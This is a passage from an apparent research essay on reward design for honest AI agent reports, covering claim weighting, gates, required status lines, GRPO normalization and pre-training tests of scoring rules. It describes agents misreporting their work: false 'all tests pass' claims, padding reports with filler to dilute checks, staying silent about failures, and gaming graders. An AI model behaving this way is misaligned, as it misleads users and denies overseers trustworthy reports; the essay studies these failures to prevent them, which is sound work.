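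For agent reports, these results support giving the task's outcome its own class rather than a large weight in a common pool. They don't show that a judge's overall score would be safe. In the science experiments, that score recovered at most 3.2 points on the corresponding measure, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the checklists from Gunjal and colleagues with five different judges. The choice of judge alone changed the results substantially, and averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge.

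The effect of a fixed weight also depends on the judge. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average score when the criterion is met and when it isn't. FaithDetector accepts 98% of true claims and 13% of false ones, a gap of 0.85, so a weight of 10 acts like 8.5. If it accepted 70% of false claims about one kind of completion, the gap would be 0.28 and the same weight would act like 2.8. Fan and colleagues found that rescaling to equalize the gaps usually made rankings worse, even with perfect knowledge of the gaps. Rescaling also magnifies the judge's noise on the criteria it judges badly.

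### When penalties are too small

In *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), an agent investigates a simulated cyberattack and can isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. It earns 1 point for each correct containment action and for each correctly identified fact about the attack. It loses 0.5 for each wrong action, up to a limit in each category, and 0.5 for each fact it leaves unknown. It also loses 2 for acting on instructions the attacker planted and 0.1 for each step. The agent's wording does not affect the reward.

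Barnes penalizes wrong actions because isolating the wrong server can take a business offline. Missed containment carries no penalty. But the penalty is too small to make an agent careful. If an action has probability p of being right, it pays when

p − 0.5·(1 − p) − 0.1 > 0

which holds for any p above 40%. Once the penalties in a category reach their limit, 10% is enough. Four leading models from the time of the study behaved accordingly, even though nobody had trained them on this reward. GPT-5.2 had the highest average reward, 3.46, and took at least one wrong containment action in 97% of episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most careful, at 72%, and had the lowest reward, 2.76.

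The total hid the problem because wrong actions lost fewer points than right ones earned. A report reward that subtracted 0.5 points for a false "all tests pass" and added 1 point for each true statement would also hide false completion claims, so a developer should track them separately from the total.

### Who sets the weights, and when?

According to Fan and colleagues, existing systems take weights from the people who design the criteria, from data on which answers people prefer, from correlations among criteria, or from adjustments during training. For agent reports, when the weights are set may matter more than who sets them.

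If a judge assigns the weights while reading the report, the agent can influence them through its wording. It could write "Critically, I verified the full directory structure" and mention only in passing, and falsely, that the tests were fine. Training would reinforce wording that led the judge to give true but trivial claims more weight and false claims less. If a developer fixes the weights beforehand, the wording can't affect them, although it can still affect the checker's verdicts.

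In experiments by Wanner and colleagues, a model labelled the importance of each claim in an answer, so a missing fact had no label. Removing the key fact left the score on vital claims almost unchanged, at 72.2% compared with 72.8%.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents to write programs along with proofs that a verifier can check. The reward divides what the agent must prove into five classes, such as what the program guarantees when it finishes and whether it stays within memory bounds. Each class has a fixed weight, and the task sets the number of things to prove in each class before the agent starts. Adding a trivially true statement to the proof earns the agent nothing. On one benchmark, models trained this way verified 93.5% of held-out programs, against 71.0% for models trained with a pass-or-fail reward.

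A developer can't foresee everything that a report should mention, because an agent might delete a database that the task never involved. But the developer can write a general rule before the task, such as "Any loss of data that the user cannot restore is critical", which can then be applied to the log before anyone reads the report.

### Weighing claims by the harm they could do

Wanner and colleagues leave open where weights should come from. For agent reports, a reasonable principle is the expected harm to a reader who relies on the claim:

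weight = (chance that the reader acts on the claim without checking it) × (cost if it is false)

The table applies this to the sample episode, with invented figures and costs in hours of the user's time.

| Claim | Chance of relying on it | Cost if false | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| All three configuration files are converted | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 |
| The backup succeeded | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
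| The directory contains 14 files | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights match the earlier division into critical and minor items. If version control had no copy of the old settings, recovering from their loss might take ten hours, and the weight of "the backup succeeded" would rise to 5.0, the highest in the table. A fixed list of important phrases would give the claim the same weight whether or not a copy existed.

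Filler gets a weight of zero because nobody is worse off if it is wrong. If the nine true claims in False success have a weight of 0.1 each, both False success and Padded score 0.9/4.9, or 0.18. So harm-based weights can stop dilution even in an ordinary weighted average, if whoever sets them recognizes every filler claim. If twenty filler claims are mistakenly given a weight of 0.1 each, Padded's score rises to 0.42. Using harm to decide which claims belong in a critical class is safer, since a small mistake about a trivial claim then has little effect on the score.

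By the same principle, a false report of failure should weigh less than a false report of success. A user who reads that two tests failed when they had passed might lose fifteen minutes checking, far less than they would lose after a false "all tests pass". A false alarm still needs some penalty, or an agent could report failure every time, but it probably shouldn't trigger a gate.

Nobody can estimate these hours precisely, but developers would only need to agree on whether each kind of claim is critical, ordinary or trivial. Several developers could label each kind and combine their votes, as TREC did.

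### Won't the agent just stop talking about completion?

Heavy weights make completion claims risky to write, even for an honest agent. Suppose a report has nine supported claims, and the agent could truthfully add that the work is finished. The checker will accept this claim with probability 0.95. Under equal weights, adding it lowers the expected score by 0.005. With a weight of 10 the loss is 0.026, and with a gate it is 0.05. Each fix for dilution therefore strengthens the incentive to leave the claim out. Silent, which never mentions the test results, scores 1.0 under the weighted average and the gate, and also under fixed shares if the rule ignores an empty class.

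Experience with agents suggests this is a real danger. In a preliminary run, Barnes trained a small model on OpenSec's rewards, and it submitted a final report in only 25% of episodes. Barnes suspects a flaw in the reward's design. Ma and colleagues warn that an agent may stop submitting anything once it has learned to expect scores near zero, so they give −1.5 to an episode without a submission.

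A required status line takes away this way out. Before the agent starts, the developer turns each part of the user's request into a line that the report must fill in. In the sample episode, an accurate version would be:

- Back up the settings: not done, the command failed
- Convert the configuration: partly done, two of three files
- Run the tests: done, two of 48 failed

Leaving out a required line counts as getting it wrong. This is stricter than an ordinary omission penalty because it applies even when everything went well. In the next table, the line on the tests is the only required line and the one critical claim. The gate also closes if that line is missing.

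| Report | Weight 10 | 60% share, empty class ignored | Gate | Weight 10 with line | 60% share with line | Gate with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| False success | 0.474 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Silent | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Terse | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.091 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Padded | 0.744 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.744 | 0.400 | 0 |
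| Vague | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.240 | 0 |

With the status line in place, Full alone scores highest under all three rules. But False success scores above Silent under the weighted average, and the two tie under fixed shares and the gate. A tie is still a problem because the checker sometimes misses a lie. If it accepts 13% of false status lines, lying earns on average 0.08 more than leaving the line out under fixed shares, and 0.13 more under the gate. A false line should therefore score lower than a missing one. Ma and colleagues order their rewards this way: an honest partial proof scores at least 0, an episode with no submission scores −1.5, and a proof that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less.

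The agent might try to avoid a penalty by writing "not checked" on every line. A complete log prevents this, because it shows whether the agent ran the tests and saw the result. If the agent never ran them, "not checked" is true and the user needs to know it. The checker should accept "partly done" only when the agent also states on that line which part is missing.

An agent can fill in the status lines correctly and still write "the service is ready for production" underneath, so the checker has to read the rest of the report too. Status lines have not been tested as part of a training reward for agent reports. But an honest agent can always complete them, so a heavy penalty for a false or missing line gives it no reason to avoid saying whether the work is finished.

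## How should the report score be combined with the reward for the task?

The agent also earns a reward for the task, which can cancel the effect of the report score. If the task grader is a language model that reads the final report before deciding whether the migration worked, False success may earn the task reward while Full, which states the failures, does not. For the honest report to earn more in total, the report score must subtract more for the false sentence than the task grader adds for it.

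*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (Fu) describes agents that guess which tests an evaluation will run, write a few easy tests, and declare the task done when those pass. It also cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on a model trained only for coding ability. Later in training, the model's honesty became "far more contingent on what it believes the grader rewards."

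The simplest remedy is to hide the report from the task grader. Ghosh does this in a task where the agent writes a small library. A correct solution passes 16 of the 17 visible tests, and the last one fails because its data contradict the instructions. Hidden tests grade the code, and a separate check compares the report with the last test run. An agent with perfect code therefore earns the reward only if it reports the failed test, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported it in all 16 episodes. But many tasks, such as market research, have no hidden tests, and the grader may have little evidence besides what the agent wrote.

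### When does admitting failure pay more?

Suppose the task has failed. If the agent admits it, it earns h. If it claims success, it earns V when the graders believe it and loses L when they catch the lie, which happens with probability d. Admitting failure pays more when

h > (1 − d)·V − d·L

or, solving for d,

d > (V − h)/(V + L)

This is the condition from Bańka and Chudziak with a reward for honest failure added. Their version also includes the effort of writing each report, but the published formula swaps the terms for the true and false reports. If a lie takes more effort to write than the truth, less checking should be enough to deter it.

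The table gives the share of lies the graders must catch when V is 1.

| Reward for admitting failure | No penalty for a lie | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 10% |

The probability d depends on how often the developer checks reports as well as on how good the checker is. FaithDetector catches 87% of unfaithful claims, so running it on a quarter of reports gives a d of about 0.22. The penalty for a lie must then exceed 3.6 if admitting failure earns nothing, but only 1.3 if admitting failure earns 0.5.

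A large reward for admitting failure creates a different problem, because the agent can give up at once and say so. Suppose an honest success earns 1 and an honest failure earns h. The checker accepts an honest account of a long episode 80% of the time, roughly FaithDetector's rate for Full under the strict rule, and always accepts "I stopped without trying." If the agent's chance of solving the task is p, trying pays when

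0.8·[p + (1 − p)·h] > h

With h = 0.3, the agent should try if its chance of success is above 11%. With h = 0.5, it should try only above 25%.

### Adding, multiplying, or putting honesty first

Let G be 1 if the task grader accepts the work, and let H be 1 if the report checker finds the report honest. Each is 0 otherwise. An attempt can succeed but have a dishonest report, for example if the migration works but the agent falsely claims to have run a linter. The next table shows the four combinations of G and H, then what a failed attempt earns when its lie fools one or both graders.

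| Attempt | G | H | Add: G + 0.5·H | Multiply: G·H | Honesty first: H·(0.3 + 0.7·G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Dishonest success | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Dishonest failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonest failure, task grader fooled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonest failure, both fooled | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

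Multiplying the two scores gives an honest failure and a dishonest failure the same zero, so the agent has no reason to admit that it failed. If the task grader can accept lies as true, the rule favors lying. For example, if the report checker misses 13% of lies and the task grader accepts all of them, a lie earns 0.13 on average and an admission earns nothing.

Ghosh's all-or-nothing reward works like multiplication, because failing any part, including the report, makes the whole reward zero. On an earlier version of the library task, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 0 in all three of its episodes, although two of its reports correctly stated that the tests had failed. Ghosh publishes the parts separately so that developers can weight them, and suggests partial credit for an honest report on unfinished work.

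Addition gives that credit. An honest failure earns w, the weight on the report score, and a dishonest one that fools nobody earns nothing. But when the task grader believes the lie, the agent keeps the task reward even if the report checker catches it. If lies fool the task grader with probability g, lying earns g + (1 − d)·w on average, so honesty pays when

w·d > g

With w = 0.1 and FaithDetector as the report checker, lies must fool the task grader less than 9% of the time for honesty to earn more than lying. Real graders can be much worse. The best judge in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* missed 87% of false successes when each method could flag 10% of episodes. With a task grader that weak, w would have to exceed 1, and an honest failure would then earn more than a dishonest success.

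In the last column, an honest report earns 0.3 whether or not the task succeeds, and success adds 0.7 only if the report is honest. To earn any reward, a lie now has to fool both graders. Even if it always fools the task grader, it earns at most 0.13 on average with FaithDetector, less than the 0.3 for admitting failure. However, the report checker's mistakes now affect the task reward too. If H requires every claim to pass, an honest ten-claim report on a successful task earns nothing about 20% of the time. If H covers only two critical claims, this falls to about 4%. The developer can also make the reward for a caught lie negative, so that admitting failure still earns more than lying when the checker misses more lies than FaithDetector does.

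### What GRPO does to the sum

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages by comparing attempts with one another. If a group of four contains one attempt of each combination, with no grader fooled, the advantages are:

| Attempt | Add, w = 0.1 | Add, w = 0.5 | Multiply | Honesty first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +1.09 | +1.34 | +1.73 | +1.65 |
| Dishonest success | +0.90 | +0.45 | −0.58 | −0.80 |
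| Honest failure | −0.90 | −0.45 | −0.58 | −0.06 |
| Dishonest failure | −1.09 | −1.34 | −0.58 | −0.80 |

With a weight of 0.1, the update strongly reinforces the dishonest success, including its false claim about the linter. It also discourages the honest admission of failure almost as strongly as it discourages the lie.

Now suppose all four attempts fail and only one admits it. The rewards are w, 0, 0 and 0. Their spread is proportional to w, so dividing by it cancels the weight. The honest attempt gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. At w = 0.1, the gap between an honest failure and a dishonest one is 2.31 in this group but only 0.20 in the mixed group, so the same weight makes honesty count almost twelve times as much when every attempt fails.

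This can be useful, since an honest report may be the only thing the agent can get right on a task it cannot solve. But the division also magnifies the checker's mistakes. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by the spread of the rewards in a group makes the update noisier when that spread is small.

Cancelling the weight can also ruin training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in a text simulation. Success was worth 10 points, and the agents received a small extra reward for predicting what they would see next. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the extra reward, and the success rate fell to 1% or less in all three runs. In the study's typical collapse, the agent learned to predict its surroundings almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agent did about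 as well as one trained without the extra reward.

Wang's extra reward applied at every step, so it could produce much larger advantages than one report score per attempt would. Still, an honesty reward might cause a similar collapse. If every attempt in a group fails, the one where the agent did almost nothing is the easiest to describe accurately, so training could reinforce doing nothing and admitting it.

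### Does it help to normalize each score separately?

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed normalizing each score before adding them:

advantage = w₁·(G − mean of G)/(spread of G) + w₂·(H − mean of H)/(spread of H)

GDPO then rescales the results across the whole training batch. When every attempt in a group fails, the first term is zero but the second still contains w₂, so the weight still has an effect unless every attempt in the batch fails.

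Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to fix a different problem, which is that GRPO gives different mixtures of rewards the same advantage. For example, a group might contain two attempts, one of them a dishonest failure. If the other is an honest success, the totals are 2 and 0 with equal weights. If it is an honest failure, the totals are 1 and 0. GRPO assigns advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases. GDPO assigns +2 and −2 in the first case and +1 and −1 in the second, before the rescaling.

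A weighted sum can also give different attempts in a group the same reward. With equal weights, an attempt that succeeds but reports dishonestly and one that fails but reports honestly both total 1. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish attempts with the same weighted total and that normalizing each reward separately generally can.

But separate normalization may not rank the two attempts as a developer would want. It gives more influence to whichever score varies less within the group:

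| Group | Dishonest success | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two dishonest successes, one honest failure, one dishonest failure | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| One honest success, two dishonest successes, one honest failure | −0.42 | −0.73 |
| Two dishonest successes, one honest failure | 0 | 0 |

The honest failure does better in the first group and worse in the second, although the developer's weights are the same. In the third group, the two normalized scores are exact opposites, so they cancel. Liu and colleagues use the same pattern of rewards as an example where GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the advantages are zero. A developer who wants honest failure to beat dishonest success should build that order into the reward, as the honesty-first rule does.

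GDPO did better than GRPO overall in their experiments, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, five times with each method, and scored correctness and format. With GDPO, average accuracy was 32.8% and 80.7% of outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. When they kept GRPO's sum but removed the division, accuracy was 29.3% and no output had the correct format. The correctness score ranged over six points and the format score over only one, so the format score may have been too small to matter without the division to magnify it. Removing the division fixed the problem with Wang's agent, but it could also make a small honesty reward ineffective.

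Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. The models learned the easier goal first, reaching a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while accuracy dipped. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Rewarding a short answer only when it was correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

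*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, similarly concludes that secondary rewards "must be gated behind correctness," after four variants of GDPO failed to beat an existing method. One of the four runs was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

The advice would be a mistake for honest reports, because an honest report matters most when the task has failed, whereas a short wrong answer is of little use. Rewarding honesty only when the task succeeds is another way of multiplying the report score by the task reward.

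Later work has questioned both GDPO's theory and its gains. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting goals interfere with each other, and proposes combining policies instead. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO and GDPO on programming problems at four model sizes. Their average pass rates differed by less than 0.2 percentage points for the three smaller models, and GDPO's was 1.6 points higher for the largest.

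The paper's own method keeps the ordinary sum but uses a divisor based on how strongly the rewards correlate, not on how widely they vary. It beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. When every attempt in a group fails, the divisor is 1, so a small honesty weight would stay small. But all attempts in a group share the same divisor, so the method can't change whether a dishonest success ranks above an honest failure.

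### What if only the task earns a reward?

A developer could leave honesty out of the reward and hope that training preserves the model's existing habit of admitting failure. In September 2026, Feng and colleagues showed that this is unreliable. Their 20 runs on arithmetic puzzles, from the first section, started from a model that already reported its failures and differed only in random seed. The researchers also repeated the training with smaller changes.

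| What differed between runs | Runs | Share of failures admitted | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 | 0.257–0.903 | 0.340–0.490 |
| How the software batched the same calculations | 6 | 0.186–0.848 | 0.327–0.463 |
| Random sampling after the halfway point | 10 | 0.112–0.880 | 0.46–0.72 |

The last row shows the widest of eight such tests, and its solve rates come from a different set of puzzles. The changes in the second row affected only rounding errors. In the 20 main runs, the models falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of their failures. The range was 2% to 59% in 19 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model.

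The instability also occurs outside admissions. When the researchers taught the model to write "Thanks for the question" in a random half of its examples, the phrase later appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of outputs, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to include the phrase, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly by the end of training. Smaller tests on some other model families showed a smaller spread in admissions.

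One suspected cause of the differences between runs was the penalty on an honest admission at the end of a failed attempt. This penalty worked against admissions in all 517 groups that Feng and colleagues examined. Protecting the words of the admission from it had helped in the small pilot mentioned in the first section, but three larger experiments, with 15 to 20 pairs of runs each, found changes in the admission rate of +0.05, +0.05 and −0.01, none clearly different from zero. Removing all negative credit for failed attempts did not detectably reduce the variation between runs, and it lowered the solve rate by about six percentage points. The penalty may lower admissions somewhat, but it doesn't explain why the runs differ so much.

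Anchoring, which penalizes the model for drifting from its starting behavior, worked better. Feng and colleagues applied the penalty only to failed attempts in the correct format. For the small model, the standard deviation of the admission rate across runs fell from 0.189 to 0.089, but the solve rate also fell by about six points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average admission rate rose from 0.32 to 0.80, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and the solve rate rose by about seven points. Anchoring only preserves existing behavior, so the starting model must already admit its failures.

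Similarly, directly rewarding admissions of failure could create or restore them only while the model still sometimes produced them. In programming tasks where the model had stopped reporting failures accurately, rewarding accurate reports did not bring them back, because no sampled attempt contained one to reinforce. A developer should therefore reward honest reports of failure from the start of training.

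### Should each claim receive its own credit?

A developer can also train on the two scores separately, so that the task score changes only how the agent works and the report score changes only how it reports. If the developer samples several reports on the same finished episode, as suggested earlier for disclosure bonuses, they all share the same task result, so GRPO compares the reports only on honesty and a false report can't gain an advantage from better work. Both updates still change the same model, so the developer has to decide how large each should be.

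OpenAI's confession method, mentioned in the first section, goes further by adding a separate output for honesty. But an honest confession helps users only if they read it, and the main report may still mislead them.

The developer can assign credit to each claim in the report instead of to the whole text. The idea predates agents. In 2023, fine-grained RLHF gave models separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness in long answers. It scored relevance and accuracy on individual phrases or sentences, and completeness on the whole answer.

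In the first section's group of Full, Silent, False success and Vague, the plain average gave False success an advantage of +0.15, so the update reinforced "all tests pass" along with the rest of the report. Suppose instead that each claim gets 1 if it is supported and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm normalizes over all 36 claims in the group, 31 of which are supported. Each supported claim then has an advantage of +0.40 and "all tests pass" has −2.49, so the update discourages that claim while still reinforcing the supported claims in the same report.

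Assigning credit per claim leaves two of the earlier problems unsolved. Every supported claim receives positive credit, including filler, so the developer still has to give irrelevant claims no credit. Omissions also go unpenalized. Silent's six claims all receive +0.40 because the missing sentence about the tests has no words to penalize, so the penalty has to fall on the whole report or on the point where the agent stopped writing.

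Training only the words of a claim may also be too narrow. When Feng and colleagues anchored only the text after the attempted solution, or only 16 tokens around the point where a report could begin, the variation between runs did not detectably fall. Anchoring only the failed reasoning before that point reduced the variation almost as much as anchoring the whole attempt. The shorter passages made up less than 5% of the text, so anchoring them may have been too weak an intervention. But an agent that spends an episode reasoning as though everything worked may find it hard to write an honest last paragraph, however the developer distributes the credit.

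### What have developers disclosed?

Developers have published more about how they measure false reports than about how they reward honest ones. OverclaimBench, by Smyth and colleagues, found misleading reports from every model tested. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims." In one card, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding work.

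Both companies also report on honesty more generally. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its recent models, because it more often followed system prompts to state things it knew to be false. OpenAI repeated the deception tests from its GPT-5 card on GPT-5.4 Thinking and added two, including one for needless requests for confirmation.

In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and cautioned that seeing no failures in them does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The card also covers cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded.

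These statements describe how models behave, not what their training rewarded. The clearest disclosures about rewards concern OpenAI's confession method and the training of GPT-5's reasoning version. According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI trained that version on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting failure. To tell whether a production model's training rewards honesty more than false reporting, an outsider would need to know how much reward an honestly reported failure gets, how often the task grader accepts a false report, and how much reward the agent loses when a checker detects one. None of the system-card statements above gives these numbers.

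## How can a rule be tested before and after training?

A developer can find many of a rule's faults before training by scoring a few reports whose correct ranking is already clear. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied a similar test to published reward functions for self-driving cars, calculating the reward each would give to two simple trips, one of which ended in a collision. Seven of the nine functions it checked gave the higher reward to the trip that ended in a collision.

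### Ranking the six sample reports

Most of the order of the sample reports is easy to agree on. Full is the best because it alone names all three failures. False success and Padded are the worst because they falsely state that all the tests pass. Silent, Terse and Vague belong in between because they leave the user uninformed but don't make that false claim. People could disagree about the order within the middle group, or about which of the two false reports is worse, so the test skips those four pairs and uses the other 11, whose order is known.

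*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule's selection error as the share of such pairs in which it gives the worse text the higher score, counting a tie as half a mistake. Choosing by coin toss would give 50%. The table shows each report's rank under the earlier rules, where 1 is the highest score and tied reports share a rank.

| Rule | Full | Silent | Terse | Vague | False success | Padded | Selection error |
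|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 27% |
| Smoothed average | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 55% |
| Sum, c = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Sum, c = 20 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 27% |
| Average plus detail bonus, λ = 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 18% |
| Average plus detail bonus, λ = 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 55% |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18% |
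| F1@10 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 55% |
| Average minus 0.2 per omission | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 18% |
| Weight of 10 on the claim about tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 18% |
| Gate on critical claims | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9% |
| Gate with a required status line | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 27% |
| Point scale for listed facts | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

Only the point scale, modelled on HealthBench, orders all 11 pairs correctly. But it scores only the items on its list, so Full would keep its perfect score even if it also included the false claim that the agent had run a linter.

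Selection error can hide important differences between rules. The plain average and the gate with a status line both have an error of 27%. The average ties Full with two reports that hide every failure and ranks Vague below both false reports, whereas the gate's only mistakes are ties among the five bad reports. A measure from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, separates the two. If a rule orders P pairs correctly, reverses Q and ties X, and the person's own order has no ties, the measure is

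(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)·(P + Q))

The measure runs from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for perfect agreement. The average scores 0.50 and the gate scores 0.67. Muslimani and colleagues gave the measure to 11 practitioners who were choosing reward functions for a small simulated task. With it, their success rate at picking one that trained well rose by 41%.

Six reports on one episode are too few to test a rule, because a developer could easily tune the rule to fit them. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) asks people to compare invented behaviours that differ in at most two features, which its researchers expect to make the comparison easier. A developer can easily produce similar pairs of reports by taking an accurate report and reversing one fact, deleting one failure, adding ten filler claims or making one specific sentence vague. If the rule gets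 a pair wrong, the developer knows which fault it rewards.

The test should also include accurate reports with unusual wording, to catch a checker that rejects too much. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) describes a validator for tool calls that rejected all 80 faulty examples, but only because it could not parse any of them.

### Does the test predict what training does?

Arunkumar and colleagues checked this on a task where they could calculate the true score. A 4-billion-parameter model had to say whether an access policy would allow a request and cite the features of the request that decided it. Because the policy is a program, they could work out exactly which features mattered. They measured the selection error of several imperfect rewards, then trained the model for 150 steps on each. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

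| Reward | Selection error | True score after training | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0% | 0.871 | Cited fewer, more relevant features |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.653 | Padded its citations |
| Recall of the deciding features, without precision | 13% | 0.692 | Padded its citations |
| Whether the decision is right | 50% | 0.714 | Learned almost nothing |

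The first two scores are averages of two runs. The last reward had by far the largest selection error but did less damage than the two that led to padding. Nearly every attempt got the decision right, so in 137 of the 150 steps the rewards within each group were equal and gave no training signal.

The direction of a reward's mistakes matters as well as their number. Rewards that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of ranking error as rewards that underrated them. When the researchers repeated the work with different software and models, they saw the same kinds of failure but much less damage, and they could not explain the difference. The test therefore predicts the kind of failure better than its severity.

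Explaining one decision is much simpler than reporting on a long episode, so the result may not carry over. If it does, the smoothed average is riskier than a rule that merely ties the bad reports, because the smoothed average ranks Padded first.

### A combined rule

The second and third rewards in that experiment failed because they had no precision term. The point scale has the same gap, and a precision-style score alone can't detect omissions. A rule for agent reports can combine both kinds of score and put a gate in front of them:

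reward = gate × (precision + checklist recall) / 2

The gate is 1 if the record contradicts no critical claim and the report mentions every critical reportable item, and 0 otherwise. Precision is S/T. Checklist recall is the share of all reportable items that the report mentions, or 1 if the episode has no reportable items.

Full scores 1. The other five reports score 0, because none of them mentions the failing tests or the unconverted file. Among reports that pass the gate, the average of the two scores still separates better from worse:

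| Change to Full | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Leaves out the failed backup | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Says the backup succeeded | 0.900 | 0.667 | 0.783 |
| Says the backup succeeded, plus 20 filler claims | 0.967 | 0.667 | 0.817 |

Adding filler still recovers some of the reward lost to a minor falsehood, but however much the agent adds, the false version scores below 0.833, the score for leaving the backup out.

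Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei trained with a similar rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. They scored answers to questions about images by a weighted sum of criteria, multiplied by a gate on the essential ones. The reward falls to zero if one essential criterion fails or two are only partly met, but not if just one is partly met. Their full method beat a reward for the final answer alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks, but it also changed how the checker worked, so the gate may explain only part of the gain.

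#### What the gate costs

As under the all-or-nothing rule, a group in which every attempt scores zero gives GRPO no training signal. Such groups could be common. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate file reviews to subagents, the agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of incomplete reviews, depending on the model. At those rates, about 47% to 100% of groups of four independent attempts would contain no honest report.

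*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes such a failure. The researchers trained a question-answering model using groups of four answers and rewarded only exact matches with the expected answer. The task reward stayed at zero throughout several hundred steps. When they instead gave credit for partial overlap, by the fifth step the rewards within groups differed.

A gate also gives little credit for fixing one fault while others remain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives that when a group of criteria must all hold, the gain from improving one is proportional to the probability that all the others hold. If an agent mentions each of two critical failures in 10% of reports, independently, it mentions both in 1%. Doubling the rate for one failure raises this only to 2%.

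Pass-or-fail rewards can also stop providing a training signal once the model does well. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of attempts without a signal rose from about 40% to 69% during training, as more groups became uniformly right or wrong. The combined rule is less prone to this problem because reports that pass the gate can still differ in precision and recall.

#### A graded version

To give failing groups a signal, the developer can replace the gate with a factor that shrinks with each critical fault:

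0.5^(critical omissions) × 0.1^(critical false claims)

The numbers 0.5 and 0.1 are illustrative. They make a false claim cost much more than an omission.

| Report | Strict gate | Graded version |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Silent, plus the failing tests and the unconverted file | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Silent, plus the failing tests | 0 | 0.333 |
| Silent | 0 | 0.125 |
| Terse | 0 | 0.125 |
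| Vague | 0 | 0.117 |
| Padded | 0 | 0.012 |
| False success | 0 | 0.011 |

The graded version gets all 11 pairs right, and each failure that the agent discloses now raises its reward. But three faults return.

A Silent report again receives some reward. If a group contains one Silent report and three False success reports, GRPO gives the Silent report an advantage of +1.73, the same as a Full report would get in its place. Training could therefore move an agent from lying to silence and leave it there if the agent never samples a more honest report.

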